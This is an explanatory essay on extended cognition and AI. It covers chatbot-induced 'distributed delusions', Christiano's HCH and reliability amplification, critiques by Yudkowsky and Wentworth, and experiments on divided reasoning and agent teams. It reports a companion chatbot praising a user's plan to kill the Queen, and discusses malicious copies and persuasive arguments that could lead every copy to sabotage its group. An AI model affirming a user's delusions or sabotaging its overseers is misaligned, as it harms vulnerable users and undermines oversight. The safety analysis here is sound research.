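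Otto could make a similar arrangement by having a friend correct the notebook every Sunday while he went on trusting it during the week. On Clark's account, the notebook would presumably still be part of Otto's mind, because he wouldn't doubt an entry when he used it. The conflict therefore arises when the same person has to trust and check an entry at the same moment. It is less serious for a group, where one member can trust a number that another has recently checked, although there is a danger that each assumes the other did the checking.

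Philosophers who study knowledge also connect trust with reliability. To know where the museum is, rather than just be right about it, Otto must have formed his belief in a reliable way. Duncan Pritchard adds that the process must be well integrated with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, so that the person's abilities deserve significant credit for the true belief. Orestis Palermos argues that someone who constantly interacts with a source can accept what it provides by default and still notice when something goes wrong. Otto meets this standard as long as he would stop at an entry in strange handwriting, even if he rarely does.

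The experienced listeners on an aircraft carrier, who notice mainly what is unexpected, seem to work this way. This takes less effort than checking everything, but it works only for people with accurate expectations. The Emirates pilots lacked them, because frequent use had made take-off figures familiar without making the pilots good at noticing a wrong one.

The same idea explains how a captain can know the ship's position without looking at any landmarks. The captain relies on a team that would probably have caught a serious error. If the team had stopped checking and got the position right by luck, the captain would have the same true belief but would hardly know the position. The fix would look the same in both cases, so to judge how far to trust the team, the captain has to find out how it works.

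### Chatbots as parts of the mind

Clark applies his view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for generative AI, using drawing and writing as examples. It also discusses the risks that people's work will become less authentic and their creative abilities will weaken.

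Unlike a notebook, which returns what its owner wrote in it, a chatbot can return something its user has never seen or accepted. If a chatbot recommends an unfamiliar restaurant, the recommendation can meet the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the user has never accepted it. In 1998, dropping the fourth condition affected mainly unusual cases, such as subliminal perception. If it were dropped now, a trusting chatbot user could count as believing a large amount of newly generated text before reading it. This seems a strong reason to keep the condition, at least for chatbots.

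Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, treats cognition as distributed to varying degrees and doesn't look for a sharp boundary. She uses Richard Heersmink's dimensions, which include how accessible and personalised a tool is, how long a person has relied on it, and how much they trust it. Accuracy isn't one of the dimensions, so a tool can become more closely integrated with someone's thinking without its information becoming more reliable.

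Osler imagines an Otto who asks a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York. The answer includes the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which doesn't exist. If the chatbot also generates a picture of him there, he might come to remember a visit that never happened. Osler locates the error in the whole process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the chatbot. She calls such cases *distributed delusions*, using the word "delusion" more loosely than a psychiatrist would.

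In other cases the false belief starts with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing his plans with Sarai, a companion chatbot made by Replika. He believed he was a Sith assassin from the *Star Wars* films. The chatbot's replies praised his training and described the plan as viable. An assessment after his arrest found that he was psychotic.

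Osler argues that Chail used Sarai to store and develop his plans, as he might have used a journal, and also experienced it as a companion who agreed with him. People are unlikely to mistake a journal for a second opinion, though it can also preserve a false belief.

People often use each other to check what is real. Osler mentions hearing a ringing noise and asking her partner whether they hear it too. The answer is informative because her partner has separate ears. A chatbot usually has no separate access to its user's life. Osler says that if she asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, the answer treats the story as true and suggests what to do. The answer agrees with the user's belief because it is based on that belief, so a user who takes it as confirmation counts the same belief twice. Bearings that all depend on one compass have the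 same weakness.

The Chail case is weaker evidence that a chatbot can lead someone to act on a delusion. People with delusions often don't act on them, and Osler suggests that Sarai's agreement may have led Chail to act on his, but she calls this speculative. He was seriously ill, and nobody can know what he would have done with only a journal. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare many people with similar delusions, some who used such chatbots and some who didn't.

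Osler's main point doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis, and she says that readers who reject distributed cognition can still accept that false answers and repeated affirmation do harm. Distributed cognition is useful in practice because it draws attention to the whole conversation. An evaluator who looked at each reply separately would catch the invented museum, but might see little wrong with a hundred sympathetic replies to a false story.

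Better fact-checking by the chatbot would help with the museum too. It would help much less with a story about a family quarrel, because the facts may not be recorded anywhere and people may disagree about what they mean. Osler also doubts that companies will discourage personal conversations, since these build trust and keep people using the product. To check an account of the quarrel, a user has to ask someone who was there or who knows the people involved. Twin Otto discovers his mistake when he reaches 51st Street and finds no museum, but someone with a mistaken account of a quarrel may never get such clear evidence.

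## The HCH proposal and its arithmetic of reliability

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a proposal in which people can consult only copies of themselves, not others whose different knowledge could help them judge a doubtful story. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too, so Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

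Christiano first posted the idea in January 2016. He wanted a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a person would conclude with far more time and help than anyone really has, and he knew of no better one. He didn't mean it as something to build, because nobody can copy a person perfectly, but engineers could try to build systems that approximate it.

### One question through three levels

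Suppose someone asks Hugh to prove that n⁵ − n is divisible by 30 for every whole number n. He can't see how to prove it all at once, but he knows that 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, so any number divisible by 2, 3 and 5 must be divisible by 30. He asks the machine three questions, one for each divisor.

Each question goes to a copy of Hugh who sees nothing else. The copy who gets the divisor 5 realises that only the remainder of n divided by 5 matters. The remainder can be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so this copy asks five questions.

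One copy on the third level gets the case where the remainder is 2. Then n⁵ − n leaves the same remainder as 2⁵ − 2 = 30, which is divisible by 5, so this copy can answer without asking anybody. The other four cases also work, so the second-level copy reports that 5 always divides n⁵ − n. The copies with the divisors 2 and 3 do the same with two and three cases, and the original Hugh combines the three answers.

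The proof takes 14 people: Hugh, three copies below him and ten below them. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, describes a similar tree for proving a mathematical conjecture and notes that copies in different branches might prove the same result thousands of times, because they mostly communicate up and down the tree.

### Why the questions have to get smaller

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh responds to a question by putting the same question to the machine, his copy will do that too, as will the copy's copy, and nobody will ever do any work.

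The process must end if every question has a whole-number size and Hugh only asks questions smaller than the one he received. A question of size 5 can then lead to a chain of at most five further questions before someone has to answer unaided. In the example, the questions shrink from covering all whole numbers and three divisors to covering one divisor, and then a single remainder.

When each subquestion is smaller than the question it came from, HCH also gives a single definite answer, provided that Hugh always responds to the same information in the same way. Hugh answers the smallest questions alone, so their answers are fixed. Those answers determine the answers to questions one size larger, and so on up to the original question.

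Without this condition, the definition may allow many answers. Suppose Hugh asks the machine his own question and repeats its answer. Then the machine imitates him correctly whether it says "yes", "no" or "Tuesday". If Hugh always contradicted the machine instead, no answer to a yes-or-no question would fit the definition.

A commenter called cousin_it raised a more worrying case, in which the machine returns a message that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same message. This would be self-consistent. Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions when the questions don't shrink. He thought designers would have to rule out the bad ones rather than count on a training method to find the right one by itself.

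### How much thinking a tree contains

cousin_it also asked for the hardest problem that a limited tree could solve. In this tree there are ten levels, and each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111.

If each person works for one day, the total is about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thinking. People on the bottom level, who cannot ask further questions, do nine tenths of it.

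How long the tree would take depends on the problem. If everyone can ask all ten questions at once, each level takes a day and the tree finishes in about ten days. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, no two people can work at the same time, and the tree takes the full three million years. The difference doesn't affect the definition, in which the machine answers instantly, but it would matter a great deal in a real system.

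Christiano guessed that this tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would spend their days doing. The thread contains no answer. Since nobody in the tree has time to learn the theory's mathematics, the guess depends on people making good use of written results they only partly understand.

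Christiano's guess also assumed that people in the tree could use *pointers*. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up reasoning, explains how these work in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A pointer refers to a particular copy at a particular moment, such as just after it has read a chapter on geometry. Anyone who receives the pointer can ask that copy a follow-up question instead of starting with one that hasn't read the chapter. The pointer can be used as often as needed, and each time the copy responds as if it had answered nothing since that moment. Real people can't return to an earlier state like this, which Ought lists as a problem.

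### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody can run a tree of a billion people, but researchers can train a model to approximate one. Christiano and colleagues made an early attempt in 2018, using a short program in place of the person. They recorded which sub-questions the program asked and how it combined the answers, and trained one model, the imitator, to make the same choices. Meanwhile, the imitator replaced the program on many more questions, answering them with help from a main model, which learned to produce the same answers directly.

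Because the second model did most of the splitting, the researchers needed to call the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times for each task:

| Task | How the program splits a question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Find an item after many rounds of a shuffle | Ask about half as many rounds, twice | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable from a list of 64 definitions | Ask for the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
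| Add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label belonging to a group of connected points | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Ask for the first step of the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

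The model learned all five tasks. Training took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, because the system also had to produce the answers that the model learned from. Each round split questions only once, but the model's answers already reflected earlier rounds, so the model could come to approximate a tree that grew deeper as training continued.

The last task breaks the rule that questions must shrink. To find the first step of a route, the program asks the model for the first step of that same route. It then compares the answer with an alternative, which may be a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever seems better. The program can also check directly whether two points are joined. Repeating a question can therefore be useful if some process keeps moving the answers closer to the truth, but the designers had to supply both the comparison and the direct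 check.

During training, the model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. A small loss like this can matter enormously in a deep tree, though it hardly matters in one round.

### How errors add up

Suppose a person needs answers from ten copies, each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and any wrong answer spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the result is wrong with probability

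1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

With 100 such answers, the probability is 63%.

Christiano's remedy is *reliability amplification*, which means combining several fallible agents so that the combination fails less often than each of them. The simplest version is to ask three copies the same question and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability e, all three are wrong with probability e³, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e). The majority is therefore wrong with probability

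3e² − 2e³.

This reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.03%. If the person takes a vote on each of the ten questions, the result is wrong about 0.3% of the time instead of 9.6%.

Whole trees are less forgiving, because people also make mistakes when they split questions and combine answers. The following figures are for trees in which everyone asks ten questions, makes independent mistakes of their own 1% or 2% of the time, and gives a wrong answer whenever they rely on one:

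| Levels | 1% mistakes, no voting | 1% mistakes, three-way votes | 2% mistakes, three-way votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 67% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| 6 | Almost 100% | 1.9% | 67% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 2.8% | Almost 100% |

Voting keeps the ten-level tree reliable when people make mistakes 1% of the time, but not when they make them 2% of the time. This is because at least one of ten votes goes wrong about 30e² of the time, where e is the error rate of the answers being voted on, and 30e² is less than e only if e is below about 3.5%. Above that level, each layer receives worse answers than the layer below it did.

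Voting also adds a lot of work in a tree, because each person now makes 30 calls instead of ten. The ten-level tree grows from 1.1 billion person-days to about 20 trillion. Distillation could avoid most of this increase. If the model learns from the majority answers after each round, the next round can call the improved model directly, and every round takes about three times as much work as it would without voting. But the trained model also makes errors, so the quality of the training limits how reliable the loop can become.

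### When the copies fail together

These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose instead that half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that mislead every copy. The vote removes almost all the other errors but none of these, so the majority is still wrong about 0.5% of the time. A result that depends on ten such votes is then wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.3% if all errors were independent.

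*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding copies can't push the error rate below that. Shared influences that never make the voters worse than chance only slow the improvement.

A common way to measure the effect is to convert N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

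N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which tested voting on competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases, seemed an obvious way to make the errors less alike, but it didn't help.

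The correlation can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.591, so by the formula even 30 different models would be worth fewer than two independent votes. Estimation is a hard case for voting because a model without accurate information about a quantity will probably misjudge it in the same direction every time.

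The results are a little better for programs written by language models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. A majority vote among three raised this to 0.90, and a vote among five raised it to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent errors would have allowed. Mixing models helped more than mixing prompts or programming languages, but no combination beat the best single model.

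None of these experiments used copies of a particular person, so they don't measure how correlated the errors of Hugh's copies would be. But copies that begin each question with the same memories and habits would probably make similar mistakes, apart from chance variation in what occurs to them.

### What Christiano's scheme requires

Christiano knew a simple vote wouldn't be enough. He worried more about copies that stop trying to help than about ordinary mistakes. In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision, then each proposes an action and votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

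If 1% of copies are malicious, about 3% of groups of three contain one. If those groups picked a proposal at random, they would choose the malicious one a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would be 1%, no better than a single copy. The scheme helps only if the two honest copies can recognise good proposals better than chance. If they choose the malicious proposal only a tenth of the time, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%, which is still ten times the rate for an ideal majority vote.

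The honest copies must also be able to agree. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks an answer at random. Three copies will give three different answers 97% of the time, so there is usually no majority. If copies with good answers can't recognise other good answers, nothing distinguishes the bad one, and voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%. A series of decisions is harder because each copy may have a different plan. The copies need a shared plan that the others can continue if the copy that proposed it fails.

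Christiano adds that the copies need roughly balanced abilities. A malicious copy that is much cleverer than the others could win every discussion. In that case, using three copies would raise the failure rate from 1% to about 3%, because there would be three chances of including a malicious one. Copies that spend part of the day criticising each other's proposals also have less time to work on the problem.

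Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, deal with the 99 good answers by having voters judge a proposed answer instead of giving their own. One copy of a model proposed an answer, and other copies voted on whether it was acceptable. If too few approved, the system generated a new answer. They tested this on a mathematics problem on which GPT-4o-mini usually gave in when a user insisted on a wrong answer. With six voters, the failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost.

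The checkers didn't need to be especially accurate. They approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones. Watts and Sokol prove that more checking can make failures as rare as one likes, provided that at least one good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this condition when there are very many possible answers. One bad answer that appeals to all the checkers would break it, so the method still depends on the copies not sharing a blind spot that leads them to approve the same bad answer.

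### Arguments that persuade every copy

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano separates random failures from failures that a particular input causes. He imagines that on one day in a million he has an urge to watch the world burn. Other copies of him could outvote the one having such a day. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

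As a defence, he proposes splitting every question until nobody has to read anything complicated enough to contain such an argument. This works only if the simplest dangerous message is more complicated than the simplest questions the group can't avoid asking. He suggests testing people with very many simple questions. He would feel fairly safe if a person had to answer only questions from the roughly 100 million most likely ones, and quite unsafe if the pool grew to 10³⁰.

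The defence has a drawback, because some skills can't be divided among copies. Someone who has learned French by hearing it may need to read a whole sentence to translate it. If each copy sees just a fragment, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes the group can still learn whatever it needs from outside.

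Splitting a question among copies may also make ordinary errors harder to notice. The bearing takers who treated directions as three digits passed on impossible numbers because they weren't thinking about what the numbers meant. Similarly, a copy that sees too little to be manipulated may not notice when its question makes no sense.

### Yudkowsky's challenges

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, doubts that a system made of good parts will itself be good. If many kind people each carry out one step of a huge computation without knowing its purpose, their kindness has no influence on the result, because none of them can tell whether it is harmful. Christiano agrees that trustworthy parts aren't enough. He thinks danger comes from particular kinds of optimisation, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some measure. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't optimise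 in these ways, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat.

Yudkowsky also doubts that such a system would be capable enough. He imagines agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and are then replaced. He asks how they could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that depends on calculus. He allows that they might do it by blindly operating a larger program, but then the program would be doing the thinking and their good intentions would be irrelevant. Christiano replied that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had little time. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether such work can be divided, and he wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

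His other main challenge is that an AI able to copy a person exactly would have to be at least as capable as that person, and probably more so, and its makers would already need a way to trust it. He finds exact imitation exciting, because a perfect imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person. But a less exact imitation might fool a human judge and still differ in dangerous ways that no judge could detect.

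Christiano accepted most of this. He didn't expect perfect imitation, and relied instead on having a stronger system supervise each weaker one, with some view of its reasoning, and on methods for finding inputs that would make the weaker one fail. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either the supervision or the reliability proved impossible. He also rejected any solution that made the AI a million times slower, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would probably be fatal, because less careful competitors would get ahead. That leaves little room for redundancy in the finished system, although a vote held only during training wouldn't slow it down.

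This exchange left the safety of HCH dependent on further methods that didn't yet exist. The disagreement about dividing work is easier to investigate because people have long divided work.

### Whether human institutions are good evidence

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks this experience counts heavily against HCH, which he calls an infinite bureaucracy. He argues that real organisations are bad at dividing intellectual work, so an organisation made of imitation people will be bad at it too. He described his argument as a one-sided rant giving his intuitions, but he defended its main points at length.

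The usual answer is that HCH would have no office politics. Wentworth replies that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and their organisations still work badly. He blames a shortage of good ways to split problems, and the difficulty of judging work in an unfamiliar field. For example, when a business owner goes to a lawyer for a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Both want a good contract, but Wentworth would expect a better one from an owner who was also a legal expert.

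He accepts that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But he objects that a general method for solving hard problems has to divide nearly every problem, including the sub-problems, and one essential piece that can't be divided can stop the whole effort. This resembles the calculation in which one wrong answer out of ten spoils the result, except that voting doesn't help, because every copy is stuck on the same piece.

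Wei Dai, who had supplied the translation example, replied that HCH differs from human institutions in two large ways. Real people have different interests and values, even when most of them consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so institutions must limit how many they use, whereas HCH could add as many coordinators as it needed. Dai pointed out that economists' explanations of organisational inefficiency mostly assume conflicting interests, and that much of the inefficiency disappears from their models without that assumption. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but thought Wentworth hadn't shown that the lessons from human institutions applied to it.

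Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who largely shared a goal, and those start-ups had plenty of coordination problems. He also doubted that a shortage of coordinators was the main problem. If it were, he would expect organisations to spend most of their budgets on coordinators, and few do. He conceded that managers might hire too few coordinators because they would compete with the managers for influence.

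Another participant in the discussion supported him with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that everyone would estimate their own risk of infection and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance, which ended most of the negotiation. People could see from the price how much their plans would affect the others, which they hadn't been able to work out from goodwill alone.

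The example shows that people with shared aims can still lack information they need, but also that they can find an easy solution. Rohin Shah, a researcher who was more hopeful about HCH, argued that a human organisation has to teach a new procedure to every employee, whereas designers who use one model for every role have to develop it only once. The designers could therefore use a much more elaborate procedure. Wentworth accepted this advantage, but said that if HCH depended on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.

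Navigation teams and cockpit crews count against the broadest form of Wentworth's claim, since both divide difficult work and do it reliably. But they repeat the same few tasks every day, using divisions of labour that earlier crews spent years or generations improving. HCH would have to divide problems that nobody has solved before. The Palau's improvised calculation is a closer comparison. It supports both sides, because the sailors found a workable way to divide the calculation but left out a term they had all been taught.

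Dai's first difference is also less of an advantage than it seems. Because the copies are all the same person, they have no conflicting interests, but they will also tend to overlook the same things. Wentworth expected persuasive errors to spread in such a tree. If a copy near the bottom makes a convincing-sounding argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, each copy above may pass it on. In a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top could be the ones Hugh finds most persuasive, whether or not they are true.

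A more substantial advantage is that copies are easy to make. One defender of HCH suggested that it could devote more than 99% of its effort to checking, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising each other, as scientists do. Wentworth replied that someone who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake can't solve the problem by hiring more judges, because choosing the judges requires the same knowledge. He seems right about questions where the copies can rely only on each other's opinions. But when they can test an answer, as the Palau's plotter did when he redrew his lines with the missing 3°, they can recognise a good one without knowing beforehand whom to trust.

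## Divided work in practice, from relay programming to teams of AI agents

In the autumn of 2018, Ought tested divided reasoning on people in a relay experiment. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. That person did the same, and the relay ended when somebody got the right answer.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The site checks each answer automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a relay had succeeded.

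From September to November, 103 programmers volunteered. They worked for about 48 hours in total, started 40 problems and solved four. By an interim count, they had taken 281 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, but 15 problems got fewer than five.

Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. The average problem received about 70 minutes of relay work, and nine out of ten remained unsolved. Ought thought the relay was probably much less efficient than a single programmer, at least with inexperienced players, but it didn't run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the problems under any conditions, and most had little practice working in a relay. The results therefore don't show how much of the failure came from dividing the work.

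### What players lost at each handover

The most obvious loss was time. Some players opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no next step. One player recalled that in a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a small task that anyone could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

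Players also lost their grounds for trusting the code, because they were mostly strangers and couldn't be confident that earlier players hadn't made mistakes. Some earlier players had. In the longest relay, 41 people worked for almost seven hours in total, and one wrong line of code survived to the end because each player's ten minutes was too little time to find it in such a large program. A navigation team's errors tend to show on the chart at the next fix, but this error apparently produced nothing a newcomer would recognise as wrong.

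Some players began trying to make the next person's work easier. They labelled their notes to show others which parts to skip, and spent whole turns tidying up. Ought found three habits that seemed to help: restating the problem more simply for the next player, writing tests for parts of the program, and keeping a list of tasks that marked good next steps. Players usually needed several attempts before they stopped trying to get as far as possible by themselves.

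The relay was a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole problem. Ought also ran a stricter test, closer to HCH, using software called Mosaic. Each participant saw a single question, could ask sub-questions, and usually had 90 seconds. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few.

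Ought was reluctant to draw conclusions, but thought factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It expected that participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and became more optimistic about limiting how much text they could read and write.

In a talk that year, Ought had described a type of problem that should be especially hard to divide, such as an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. Someone who reaches that point has already solved many easier exercises and built up concepts from them. People who each have 15 minutes can't do this, so they would have to write the concepts down in a form that a stranger could use immediately. The speaker was not sure how to do that.

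### Models that call other models

Language models have a similar limit. The most text a model can take in at once is called its *context window*, and its answers tend to get worse as the window fills. Dividing a task lets each call to the model work with less text.

In one common design, a lead agent splits up the task, gives each of several subagents its own instructions, and combines their reports. In another, a model makes a recursive call, which pauses its work and opens a fresh context for a smaller problem. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines such calls so that only the answer returns to the caller. This saves space but narrows the caller's horizon of observation. Unlike the quartermaster who corrected the novice's turning point, the caller cannot see the method behind the answer.

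Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, combined recursive calls with storage outside the model. They put the whole input in a programming environment and gave the model only the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then wrote short programs to search the text, split it into pieces and call a model on each piece. It also stored the results in the environment, so it never had to read everything itself.

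The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2025, on four kinds of task. The sub-calls went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to save money.

| Method | Questions about a large program | Questions across 1,000 documents | Sorting and counting items in a long list | Comparing pairs of items in a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text directly | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
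| Text stored outside, no sub-calls | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
| One level of sub-calls | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Up to three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

The score was zero because the thousand documents didn't fit in the model's context window. Storing the text outside the model accounts for most of the gain on the first two tasks, where the answer depends on a few passages that a program can search for. Sub-calls matter more on the last two tasks, which require interpreting almost every item in the list. Without sub-calls, the model matched keywords instead.

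Deeper recursion did not always help. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, the score on the counting task fell from 48 with one level to 32 with up to three. This model often made programming errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. On the thousand documents, however, its score rose from 45 to 69.

How the model split the problem also mattered. Zhang and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-5.2, a set of long reasoning problems made of linked parts. It solved 39% without recursive calls, 51% with them, and 66% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints reduced its score from 26% to 6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32%. A bad split can therefore be worse than not splitting the problem at all, as John Wentworth's criticism of HCH would suggest. In this test, people supplied some of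 the skill that an amplified system would eventually need itself.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of finding a good split by using a task with a well-known one. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk can be moved at a time, and never onto a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks used in the paper required 1,048,575. In earlier tests cited in the paper, leading models of the time solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

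Each call to the model made one move. The model received the rules, the previous move, the disks' current positions and a strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. It then output the move and the new positions, which went to the next call.

This is also a relay, but each worker needs only the position of the disks and the previous move. In the programming relay, players had to work out from long notes what was still relevant.

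The system chose each move by a vote. It kept asking for answers until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, a required lead of *k* votes produces the right answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

Suppose the model gets one move in 500 wrong, and its errors are independent. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it a 1.5% chance of completing the puzzle, and a lead of three gives it a 99% chance. Step size also matters. A call that made 1,000 moves at once would get them all right only about 14% of the time, so few of its answers would match.

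Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because the model had often started to argue in circles by then. About one in ten of these answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 of the shorter ones. An earlier version of the system had tried to repair answers in the wrong format, but they discarded these too, because bad formatting was often a sign of confused reasoning.

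Discarding overly long answers barely changed the average error rate, because few answers were that long. It mainly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent, this should have happened at most once or twice in the whole puzzle, but without the discards it happened much more often.

The system made every move correctly. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million calls in total, and the extra votes on difficult moves added very little to the cost. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning. Another model made fewer errors per move but would have cost thousands of dollars more. In theory, the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of moves, because a longer task needs a slightly larger lead in each vote.

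### Why this task suits voting

Every move in the puzzle has one right answer under the strategy, written in a fixed format, so a simple program can count matching votes. The moves are about equally difficult, and the model nearly always gets them right in a single call. The researchers knew the correct answers in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and work out how many votes ahead an answer had to be. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times.

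Few real problems have all these features. Two good plans for a transit system will not match word for word, and nobody knows beforehand how often a model's plans are bad. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution*, carrying out a known plan, from *insight*, finding one, and they tested only execution. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, so the result is useful evidence about reliability but shows little about how much a divided system can work out for itself.

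Even here, the vote nearly failed on one move. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds because the model often misread which end of a list stood for the top of a peg. It then tried to move disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The model placed disk 13 at one end of the list in some wrong answers and at the other end in others, so they counted as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move.

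Both wrong answers passed the format check, which required each of the 20 disks to appear exactly once. A program that also checked whether any disk was on a smaller one would have rejected both. The researchers left out such tools to test the model itself, but a system built for practical use would have no reason to omit them. Such a check doesn't depend on the model's reading, so it works even when most of the votes are wrong.

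In a smaller experiment, the agents had to work out how to divide the problem themselves. Some proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and pairs of six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. This is closer to amplification, though multiplication also has a single right answer and well-known ways to divide it.

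### When a team does better than one agent

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested less orderly work and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, a lead agent directed subagents. In the second, agents debated as equals. The third combined a lead agent with some discussion among subagents. In the fourth, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

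The researchers tried 260 combinations of design, model and type of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are the average success rates for one agent and for a lead agent with subagents:

| Task | One agent | Lead agent with subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Research on web pages | 31.8% | About the same | +0.2% |
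| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions divide well. One subagent can read the news while another reads a company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, and none has to wait for the others. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, arranged the blocks and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check supplies that every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. Agents that worked separately did even worse, with a success rate of 17%.

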